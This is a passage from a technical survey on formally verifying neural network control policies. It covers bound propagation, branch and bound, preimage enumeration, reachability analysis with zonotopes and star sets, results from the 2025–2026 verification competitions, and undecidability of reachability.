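This is smallest at $d = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5. The vehicle therefore stays at least half a metre away, so the next move is safe. Here the bound equals the true minimum, because the vehicle doesn't move at half a metre. In a network with many layers, the bound is usually looser because the gaps between lines and units accumulate. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to optimizing the slopes $\alpha$ to tighten the final bound.

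An enclosure of the outputs that only partly overlaps the forbidden set leaves the answer unknown, as with enclosures of states. Under the survey's formal definition of the enclosure method, however, there is a violation if and only if $\mathcal{R}(X) \subseteq Y$, meaning that the whole enclosure $\mathcal{R}(X)$ lies in the forbidden set $Y$. Suppose the toy vehicle moved $\max(0,\ 1.5d - 1)$ metres. From 4 metres it would move 5 and crash, while from half a metre it would stand still. The exact set of remaining gaps runs from −1 to about 0.67, which is only partly forbidden, so under the definition taken literally there would be no violation.

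### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the region and bound each part separately. For the toy vehicle, even plain intervals work once the region is split in the middle, at 2.25 metres. In the lower half, from 0.5 to 2.25 metres, the vehicle moves at most 0.125 metres, so the gap is at least 0.375 metres. In the upper half, it moves at most 1 metre, so the gap is at least $2.25 - 1 = 1.25$ metres. Both bounds are positive, so the result changes from "unknown" to "safe".

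Branch and bound repeats this step. It discards every part that the bounds prove safe, stops if it finds a counterexample, and divides whatever is left. Smaller parts have tighter bounds, because the ranges $[l, u]$ shrink and fewer units switch within them. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN is fast in large part because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time.

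The verifier can split either the inputs or the cases of the ReLU units. Splitting inputs suits policies with few inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would give $2^{3072}$, so for such networks tools usually split ReLU units and use the assumed cases when computing the bounds. The "β" stands for a method of doing this efficiently. Splitting units ends after at most $2^n$ parts, when every unit has a fixed case and the problem is linear. If the true minimum is exactly zero, splitting inputs may never end, because no part containing the point where it occurs gets a positive bound. Both methods take exponentially long in the worst case, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

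### Listing every unsafe input

A counterexample shows one input on which a policy fails, but developers may want to find all such inputs. They could then collect more training data for those cases, repair the network or judge how serious the fault is. *PREMAP* (2024) uses the term preimage for the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. The preimage of "drive left", for example, contains all the car positions in which a controller would steer left.

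Exact enumeration divides the input region into pieces on which the network is linear. In each piece, the inputs that produce the given output form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The preimage is the union of these polytopes. The number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of unsafe inputs is finite, but counting them is #P-hard. The class #P covers counting solutions, while NP covers deciding whether one exists. In the 3-SAT network, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so a program that counted counterexamples would also count solutions. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a counter has to account for all of them, so counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, fast algorithms decide whether a formula with only two terms per clause has a solution, but counting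 its solutions is still #P-hard.

Approximate methods list only part of the preimage or include a few wrong entries. The survey illustrates this trade-off with results from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. They tested the methods on VCAS, a family of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and on policies trained with reinforcement learning, including one for Dubins Rejoin, a formation-flying task.

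| Task | Method | Regions listed | Share of preimage covered | Wrong inputs in the list | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP uses linear bounds and branch and bound, so every input in its list has the given output. RF-ProVe, which the 2025 paper introduces, learns the list from examples. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to separate inputs with the given output from the rest. Each tree cuts the input region into boxes. RF-ProVe then tests every promising box with new random inputs and keeps the box only if they all have the given output.

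The number of test inputs follows from a short calculation. If less than a fraction $R$ of a box has the given output, $n$ random inputs all have it with a probability below $R^n$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

With $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the values used in the experiments, $n$ is 1,379. A box with more than 0.5% wrong inputs would pass less than once in a thousand tests, but among a hundred such boxes, the chance that at least one passes could be almost 10%. Even so, 0.3% of the listed inputs for Dubins Rejoin were wrong with the test, compared with 3.4% without it.

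The coverage of about 90% for VCAS is a target that the researchers set, so it does not show the limit of either method. They estimated the coverage from random samples. The VCAS task was to find all inputs for which the first of nine outputs is the largest. That output is one particular advisory and not necessarily a dangerous one, although the survey describes the table as covering unsafe inputs.

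If the output were dangerous, a list of 90% of the inputs that lead to it would be useful for finding and studying faults, but it wouldn't show that the remaining inputs are safe. A component that blocked only the listed inputs would let the other tenth of the dangerous ones through. Showing that all unlisted inputs are safe requires an over-approximation, which contains the entire preimage and some harmless inputs as well. *PREMAP* can compute this too.

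### The 2026 verification competition

The yearly neural network verification competition gives all tools the same questions and cloud computers of equal cost. The final ranking had seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years.

The best-known control benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the system issues whichever of five advisories has the lowest score. The networks approximate a table of scores that engineers had already computed, so they did not learn by trial and error, but a verifier checks them like any other policy. One of the benchmark's ten properties is that "clear of conflict"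 must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 questions. In the first studies, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for nearly all of the first fifty.

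Other control benchmarks gave more mixed results:

| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters per network | Questions | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Camera-based steering of a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 9 |
| Cersyve | Functions meant to prove that a controller stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | 2 |

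A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Nine tools solved every question about the networks with 203,000 parameters, but on the quadrotor benchmark, with 275 parameters, the third-best tool solved only 9 of 80. All four benchmarks have at most six inputs, while a policy that acts directly on camera images has thousands. The taxiing benchmark needs only four inputs because it generates its images from them inside the network.

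### Wrong answers by verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the competition's regular track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers penalised. On ACAS Xu, Agate gave 46 such answers, ACT gave 3 and nnenum gave 1. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of safety. Agate, with 955 penalties in total, had a late bug that garbled its counterexamples, so its total is a poor measure of how often it would declare an unsafe network safe.

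Even α,β-CROWN had one penalty. It came from a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which the tool's own developers had proposed.

These counts can also miss errors. For most questions nobody knows the right answer, so a false "safe" goes unpenalised unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and an optimisation search, which does not prove safety, and its developer states that its "safe" verdicts are unsound. It still received credit for 115 of these verdicts on ACAS Xu without a penalty, though they may all be correct.

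Verifiers usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so an answer close to the boundary may also depend on the software that runs the network. On a cruise control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and PyRAT refuted 17. That makes 51 answers, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least once, yet neither received a penalty. The competition's tolerance rule could explain this, because a counterexample that misses the forbidden output by at most 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a tool that answered "safe".

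Vibecheck, which came second overall without a penalty, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its results are good evidence that it works, but a user who needs certainty would want a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers list such proofs for "safe" verdicts as a long-term goal. Counterexamples are already easy to check by running the network on them.

### From one decision to a whole run

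A one-step proof covers only the states in the starting region, and the next state may lie outside it. The toy vehicle stays inside this region. From any distance between 0.5 and 4 metres, its next distance is between 0.5 and 3 metres, so the same proof applies to every later move.

The altered vehicle, which always moves at least 0.1 metres a second, also passes the one-step check, because the smallest gap after one move is 0.4 metres. But 0.4 lies outside the region, so the proof doesn't cover the second move, and if the vehicle starts half a metre from the obstacle, it hits it in the fifth second. To extend a one-step result to a run, one therefore has to show that the next move avoids a collision and also where that move leaves the agent.

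Most ACAS Xu properties do not specify where the aircraft end up. A network that never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead may still advise a turn that is too weak or comes too late. Conversely, the 47 counterexamples in the competition do not necessarily lead to collisions, since the aircraft may never reach those states, or later advisories may correct the mistake. Whether a collision occurs depends on how the aircraft move between decisions, which the network alone does not determine.

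## Computing where the agent can go within a fixed time

Forward reachability analysis extends the one-step check to whole runs. It encloses every state the closed loop can be in after one decision, takes that enclosure as the starting region for the next decision, and continues until the horizon. Write $\pi(s)$ for the policy's action in state $s$ and $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$. The procedure is:

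1. Let $R_0$ be a set that contains the whole initial set and no unsafe state.
2. Enclose the policy's outputs: compute a set that contains $\pi(s)$ for every $s$ in $R_k$.
3. Push the states through the dynamics: compute a set $R_{k+1}$ that contains $f(s,\pi(s))$ for every $s$ in $R_k$.
4. If $R_{k+1}$ overlaps the unsafe set, stop with the answer "unknown".
5. Otherwise continue from step 2 with $R_{k+1}$. At the horizon, answer "safe".

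A "safe" answer is proved by induction. Every run starts in $R_0$, and if its state after $k$ decisions lies in $R_k$, its next state lies in $R_{k+1}$. Bound propagation can enclose the policy's outputs, as it does for single decisions. It can also enclose the next state directly, as Li and colleagues do by bounding the policy and dynamics as one function and repeating the calculation for every time step.

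The proof holds however loose the enclosures are, but the error accumulates because an unreachable state included after one decision leads to more unreachable states being included after the next.

### The toy vehicle in boxes

The toy vehicle shows how quickly this happens. It starts 8 to 10 metres from the obstacle and moves $v = \max(0,\ 0.5d - 1)$ metres each second, where $d$ is its current distance from the obstacle. While $d$ is at least 2, the next distance is exactly $0.5d + 1$, so the true reachable sets shrink from $[8, 10]$ to $[5, 6]$, $[3.5, 4]$ and then $[2.75, 3]$ over three seconds.

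A tool that stores one interval for $d$ and another for $v$ loses the connection between them, as in the one-step check. From $d$ in $[8, 10]$ it computes $v$ in $[3, 4]$ and then a next distance in $[8-4,\ 10-3] = [4, 7]$. After three seconds the enclosure reaches down to −0.5 metres, so the tool raises a false alarm.

| Time | Exact set | One box | Two boxes, from [8, 9] and [9, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|
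| 1 s | [5, 6] | [4, 7] | [4.5, 6] and [5, 6.5] |
| 2 s | [3.5, 4] | [1.5, 6] | [2.5, 4.75] and [2.75, 5] |
| 3 s | [2.75, 3] | [−0.5, 6] | [1.13, 4.5] and [1.25, 4.63] |
| 4 s | [2.38, 2.5] | (stopped) | [−0.13, 4.5] and [−0.06, 4.63] |

The exact set halves in width every second while the box widens by half, so the ratio between their widths triples every second. Splitting the initial set in two delays the false alarm by one second, and splitting it in four delays it until the sixth second. Over an unlimited horizon, no finite number of parts prevents the false alarm unless the tool splits again along the way. Once a box straddles 2 metres, its upper end stays where it is and its lower end falls by the same amount every second.

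As with single decisions, splitting also becomes expensive when there are many variables: ten parts for each of 12 variables make a trillion boxes.

The better remedy is to keep the relation between distance and move. Write the initial distance as $d = 9 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then $v = 3.5 + 0.5\alpha$, and the subtraction gives

$$d - v = 5.5 + 0.5\alpha,$$

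which is the exact set $[5, 6]$. The next two seconds give $3.75 + 0.25\alpha$ and $2.875 + 0.125\alpha$, again without error. The symbol $\alpha$ identifies the start state, and because it appears in both quantities, most of it cancels.

### What different sets keep

This way of writing a set is a zonotope. In several dimensions it has a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_i$, and it consists of all points

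$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

Zonotopes also handle rotation well, which matters because an oscillating system traces circles when its position is plotted against its velocity. Suppose each time step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide. After eight steps the true square has returned to where it began, but a tool that replaces the set with such a box at every step has one 16 times as wide. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it because rotating its centre and directions rotates the set exactly.

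Error returns when a ReLU unit switches within the set. Let the toy vehicle start between 1 and 5 metres, so $d = 3 + 2\alpha$. The weighted sum inside the unit is $0.5 + \alpha$, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the vehicle stands still for part of this range. A zonotope can't contain a bend. It therefore encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines and represents the distance between them by a new symbol $\varepsilon$, also between −1 and 1:

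$$v = 0.5625 + 0.75\alpha + 0.1875\varepsilon, \qquad d - v = 2.4375 + 1.25\alpha - 0.1875\varepsilon.$$

The resulting range is $[1, 3.875]$, compared with an exact range of $[1, 3.5]$. Plain intervals give $[-0.5, 5]$ and another false alarm.

A star set removes the remaining error by allowing any linear inequalities on the symbols instead of only $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. The unit is active when $\alpha \ge -0.5$, so the set splits at $\alpha = -0.5$ into two stars. The next distance is $2.5 + \alpha$ for $\alpha$ in $[-0.5, 1]$ and $3 + 2\alpha$ for $\alpha$ in $[-1, -0.5]$. Together the two stars cover exactly 1 to 3.5 metres, but the analysis now has to follow both.

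Linear terms alone can't represent curved relations exactly. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, air drag is proportional to the square of the speed. For a speed of $30 + \alpha$, the square is $900 + 60\alpha + \alpha^2$. A zonotope has to replace $\alpha^2$ with a new independent symbol, while a polynomial zonotope stores the power itself. Taylor models also store a polynomial, along with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

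| Set | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The range of each variable, but no relations | Two numbers per variable, so it is the cheapest |
| Zonotope | Linear relations between variables | A new direction for every unit it approximates; tools merge directions to limit their number, which loosens the set |
| Star set | Linear relations and the conditions for each ReLU case; exact for ReLU networks with linear dynamics | Up to twice as many sets for each switching unit, and a linear program to find each range |
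| Polynomial zonotope | Curved relations | More terms to store, and ranges and overlaps that are harder to compute |
| Taylor model | Curved relations to the start state, with a bound on the error | A number of terms that grows steeply with variables and degree, and an error interval that accumulates |

A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 10 terms in two variables but up to 455 in twelve. Tools therefore often use less precision than their representation allows. In the 2026 ARCH competition, for instance, JuliaReach used Taylor models of degree 1 in the start state on every benchmark for which Sasaki and colleagues list the settings, so the models kept only linear dependence on the start state.

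### Between two decisions

A real vehicle moves continuously, but its policy usually reads the state and chooses an action at fixed intervals. The action stays constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold. An enclosure of the vehicle's possible states at the times of these readings doesn't bound its states between them.

A method that checks for collisions only at fixed intervals can miss one that happens between checks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, with two aircraft flying at 700 and 600 feet per second. The ACAS Xu networks issue a new advisory every second, and a collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. Head on, the aircraft close 1,300 feet in a second, but the collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could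 cross the whole zone between two checks made a second apart. The paper criticises an earlier method for not covering the time between checks.

They close it with validated simulation, which computes two boxes per decision. One covers the whole interval between decisions, and a tighter one covers its end. To find the box for the interval, the method guesses a box $B$ and checks whether

$$S + [0, T] \cdot f(B, u) \subseteq B.$$

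Here $S$ is the box of states at the start of the interval, $T$ its length, $u$ the constant action, and $f$ the rate of change of the state. If the inclusion holds, no run from $S$ can leave $B$ during the interval, because even the most extreme rate of change in $B$ is too small to carry it out. Otherwise the method tries a larger $B$. To compute the box at the end of the interval, it integrates the equations numerically and adds a bound on the integration error. Dividing the interval into shorter pieces makes both boxes tighter.

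A network that chooses among a few advisories makes the analysis branch. If the enclosure of its scores leaves more than one advisory possible, the analysis has to follow each of them. With five advisories and one choice per second, a 20-second horizon allows up to $5^{20}$ branches, or about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues store each box together with the advisory in force, which keeps states reached by turning left separate from those reached by turning right. They use enclosures because exact reachability is undecidable for nonlinear dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance.

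### An emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning

One early success with star sets involved a car that learned to brake for a stationary obstacle. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019), Tran, Cai and colleagues trained the car's policy for 1,000 episodes in the driving simulator CARLA, using deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that handles continuous actions such as brake pressure. The policy took distance and speed as inputs, passed them through layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units, and output a braking force 15 times a second. The reward penalised both collisions and stopping too far from the obstacle.

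The researchers fitted a linear model of the car's motion and trained another network, with 80 units, to convert braking force and speed into acceleration. With this second network, enclosures made of boxes or ordinary polyhedra became too loose to be useful after only two steps, even though the initial set was just 0.5 metres and 0.3 metres per second wide. The network's two inputs depend on each other, because the policy chooses the force according to the speed, but those methods combined every possible force with every possible speed.

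Star sets keep the relation between the force and the speed because both are expressed in the same symbols. The exact method took 831 seconds for 50 steps because the number of stars kept growing. A faster version, which replaced all the stars with one box after each step, took 104 seconds and had almost no error for the first 45 steps. Using a box added little error here, apparently because the important relations arise within a step, between the speed and the force that responds to it.

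The car counted as safe only if, at every step, it could still avoid the obstacle by braking fully. Tran and colleagues raised the initial speed until the proof failed. The highest speed they could prove safe was 26 metres per second at 90 to 100 metres from the obstacle, 10 at 40 to 50 metres, and 4 at 10 to 20 metres.

The result covers only the region in which their method found a proof of safety, although they describe it as the entire region in which safety is guaranteed. By their estimate of the stopping distance, $v^2/25$ metres, full braking can stop a car within 40 metres even at 31 metres per second, far above the proved 10. The gap may come from a policy that brakes gently or from loose bounds, and we can't tell which from an "uncertain" verdict.

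The search also covered only 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds. In an example run, the car took 128 steps to stop, 1.88 metres from the obstacle. The proof therefore shows that full braking would still work after 3.3 seconds, but not that the policy will brake in time.

### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 ARCH competition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server, and did not rank them. The tools combine the set representations in different ways:

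- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and integrates them with its own methods for the dynamics.
- CROWN-Reach encloses the network with linear bounds and the motion with Taylor models, and splits the initial set where necessary.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion.
- immrax uses intervals or polytopes, together with linear bounds for the network.

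The table covers every benchmark except the aircraft one and every tool except immrax. "Proved" and "refuted" refer to the required property, which for some benchmarks, such as the unicycle and the quadrotor, requires the agent to reach a goal. A dash means the organisers do not report that network size or result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Horizon (decisions) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
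|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU network | 4 | – | 20 s (20) | Proved, 9.0 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 66 s |
| Cart on a spring, two smooth networks | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | Proved, 2.4 and 4.7 s | Proved, 5.9 and 7.1 s | Proved, 0.1 s each |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | Proved, 7.1 s |
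| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s (20) | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | – | 1 s (20) | Open | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | – | 0.4 s (20) | Refuted, 5.6 s | Refuted, 1.2 s | Refuted, 0.4 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | – | 2 s (20) | Refuted, 6.8 s | Refuted, 6.1 s | Refuted, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s (30) | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 7.2 s |
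| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Open |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Open |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | Open | – | Open |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 10 s (500) | Proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | Open | – |

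(CROWN-Reach's row for the pole carries the label "Balancing" in the organisers' results, which almost certainly means the same benchmark.)

Only the docking controller and the two navigation controllers certainly come from reinforcement learning. Most of the others imitate model predictive control, examples or a known formula, and Sasaki and colleagues do not say how the rest were trained. For policies known to come from reinforcement learning, the competition therefore produced two proofs about a simple robot and left one question about a spacecraft open.

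The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand units. Tools have verified single decisions by larger networks, but here they must also follow the agent's motion and feed every enclosure back into the network. The number of decisions seems to matter a great deal. The pole on a cart has only four state variables, but its controller acts 50 times a second, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent steps loosen the enclosures.

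The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, when the organisers used the same benchmarks. The clearest progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

### Cruise control, seven years apart

All four tools proved the cruise control property. Each computed the ranges of possible values for the actual and required gaps between the cars over the five seconds, and the two ranges never overlapped. This comparison ignores that both gaps depend on the follower's speed, but the margin in this benchmark is so wide that even a car that never brakes would pass.

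Tran and colleagues studied the same scenario in 2019, with the same equations and initial set and a network of the same size. They divided the lead car's starting positions into ten slices of 2 metres, and each slice took 289 to 360 seconds, about 51 minutes in total. In 2026, the three tools that model the sample-and-hold took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds for the whole range. Some of this improvement is due to hardware, because the 2019 computer had four cores and the 2026 server had 64.

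Tran's group also tried networks with three, seven and ten hidden layers. Verification was inconclusive for the ten-layer network in five of the ten slices, and it took up to 64 minutes per slice. When the researchers moved the lead car closer, to an initial gap of 54 to 60 metres, random simulation found violations for all four networks even though the follower braked. A version of the benchmark with that initial set would test a controller's braking better than the version that every tool can prove safe.

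### VerticalCAS

In the VerticalCAS aircraft benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds, so the aircraft can lose only about 30 feet of height.

Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, with five hidden layers of 20 units. The inputs are the altitude difference, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The outputs are scores for nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strengthened climb at 2,500 feet per minute. (Sasaki and colleagues print "feet per second", but that speed would be supersonic.) After an ordinary advisory to climb, the pilot may accelerate upwards at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration.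 After a strengthened advisory, only $g/3$ is possible. A pilot who already complies with a repeated advisory does not accelerate.

The tools analyzed four rates of descent and two kinds of pilot. One pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and the other always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Least favourable acceleration |
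|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same answers in all eight cases. JuliaReach examined only the middle acceleration, and its answers matched theirs in those four cases. None of the three tools took longer than 0.4 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs because neither supports switching between several networks.

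Several of the refutations are not the networks' fault. With the strongest permitted climb, $g/3$ or about 10.7 feet per second squared, an aircraft that starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second still loses

$$28.5 \cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10.7 \cdot 2^2 \approx 35.5$$

feet in two seconds. That is more than the 33 feet available from the most favourable start, so every run violates the requirement, whatever the networks advise. At 25.5 feet per second the loss is 29.5 feet, which makes a violation unavoidable for starts less than 129.5 feet above the intruder. No amount of retraining would turn either answer into "proved".

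At 22.5 feet per second, the advice matters. An immediate climb at $g/3$ would lose at most 23.5 feet of altitude, while one at $g/4$ would lose 31.3 feet after three seconds. The networks could have prevented this violation by issuing a strengthened climb advisory immediately.

The formal requirement covers every sequence of accelerations the pilot may choose, up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ from one start. A single bad sequence is enough to refute it, so the refutations are valid. But the proof for 19.5 feet per second is incomplete because it covers only the "least favourable" pilot, who picks whatever acceleration brings the aircraft closer in the current second. That choice also changes the climb rate and therefore the later advisories, so some other sequence might do more harm over ten seconds, and none of the tools ruled this out.

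### What made the other benchmarks easy or hard

The two navigation controllers perform the same task with networks of the same size. Developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning. They trained the other, the robust controller, on sets that represent uncertainty about the state, adjusting its weights to suit whole sets instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the standard one because it had to split the problem repeatedly. CROWN-Reach used 25 parts for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one, while JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. The training method can therefore make verification much faster, although a comparison of two networks can't show how reliably it does so.

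The names of the double pendulum controllers are misleading in this respect. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed that the "more robust" one can become unsafe. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach did so with a run from the corner of the initial set where both angles and both speeds are highest, and they proved the "less robust" one safe. However, the "more robust" controller had to keep every variable between −1.5 and 1.5, while the other was allowed a wider range, from −1.7 to 2.

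Splitting the initial set can make verification much slower. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach proved the property only after its developers shrank six of the initial ranges to a hundredth of their width, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. For docking, JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of initial speeds in both directions. The craft then starts at no more than half the original top speed, far below the limit, which removes most of the difficulty.

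Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the full docking problem to its curved speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement. That explanation seems incomplete, because CORA's enclosure of the motion itself grew explosively and would have done so with any speed limit.

The results of immrax should be read separately because the tool omits the sample-and-hold and treats the network as reacting continuously. It reported six results, including a proof of the cruise control property in 0.12 seconds. Its result on the single pendulum contradicted those of the other three tools. The pendulum must be within a certain range of angles from half a second onwards, and with continuous feedback a run from the corner of the initial set reaches that range too late. Both answers can be right because the closed loops are different. A proof for one controller timing doesn't carry over to another, even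 if the new timing lets the controller react faster. On attitude control, the organisers' table lists immrax's result as a refutation, but the accompanying text describes the property as verified.

### Reachability checks on a navigating robot

Reinforcement learning researchers have begun to use such tools to evaluate their own policies. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated TurtleBot3 to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle incurred a cost of 1. Their method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, while most earlier methods limit the average over all episodes.

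After training, the researchers applied POLAR, a Taylor-model tool, to each state from recorded runs. POLAR encloses every action the policy could choose if each of its inputs were wrong by up to 0.01. From this enclosure, they combined the lowest, middle and highest forward speeds with the lowest, middle and highest turning speeds, giving nine combinations. They simulated the robot's motion under each combination until the next decision and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. The check took 2.5 seconds per state, or almost four minutes per run.

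They compared VIA with six other methods, using five training runs for each. Three of the six appear here:

| Method | Limit on cost | Reached the goal | Collided | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | On the average | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | On the average | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA | On the worst tenth | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

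RCPO had the lowest average cost, but VIA had fewer collisions and more states that passed the check. He and colleagues conclude that the check reveals risks that don't show up in average cost. The results for TD3 weaken this conclusion, because TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO, yet a slightly larger share of its states passed.

Most states on the way to a collision are harmless if only the next move is considered. Even in runs that ended in a collision, 85% of TD3's states passed this one-move check. VIA's states passed 99.1% of the time, but a run has about 90 states, so each run still contains nearly one failing state on average.

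The physical trials show the same problem. The researchers transferred the VIA policy to another robot, a Clearpath Jackal, and ran 500 trials in a laboratory. Collisions rose almost fivefold, from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the share of states that passed stayed practically the same, at 99.2%. That share is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will crash, although He and colleagues take its stability as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins.

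He and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the bounds on the actions and that nine sampled actions do not prove the closed loop safe. Their check also starts over at every recorded state, so it never computes where the robot could be after two decisions. That would require a model of how the laser readings change with the robot's position, because the policy's next input depends on them. The navigation controllers in the ARCH competition need no such model because they receive the robot's exact position, direction and speed.

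## Proving that the agent stays safe for all time

A forward reachability analysis checks safety only up to its horizon, and extending the horizon still leaves later times unchecked. The altered toy vehicle, which always moves at least 0.1 metres a second, starts 8 metres away, stays safe for 26 seconds and then hits the obstacle. A robot that runs all day needs a proof without a time limit. Such proofs exist for some agents, but no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it stays safe forever.

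### What no algorithm can decide

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that whether an agent can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable for closed loops with ReLU networks. This holds even if the environment only stores the network's output as the next state. It also holds when there is a single start state and the networks have just three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

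The proof turns a program for a two-counter machine into a policy. A two-counter machine is a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, which hold whole numbers from zero upwards. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is at zero, or jump to another instruction if the counter is at zero. The last instruction stops the machine. Even for machines this simple, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the machine will ever stop.

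Three numbers describe the machine completely: the current line $p$ and the two counters. The network has to compute the next three numbers from them, so it must recognise which line the machine is on. ReLU units can do this. For whole numbers $p$, the expression

$$a = \max(0,\ p-\ell+1) - 2\max(0,\ p-\ell) + \max(0,\ p-\ell-1)$$

equals 1 on line $\ell$ and 0 on every other line. With its help, one can write each instruction on line $\ell$ as a short formula for a counter $c$ and the line number $p$:

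- Add one: $c$ becomes $c + a$, and $p$ becomes $p + a$.
- Subtract one: $c$ becomes $\max(0,\ c - a)$, and $p$ becomes $p + a$.
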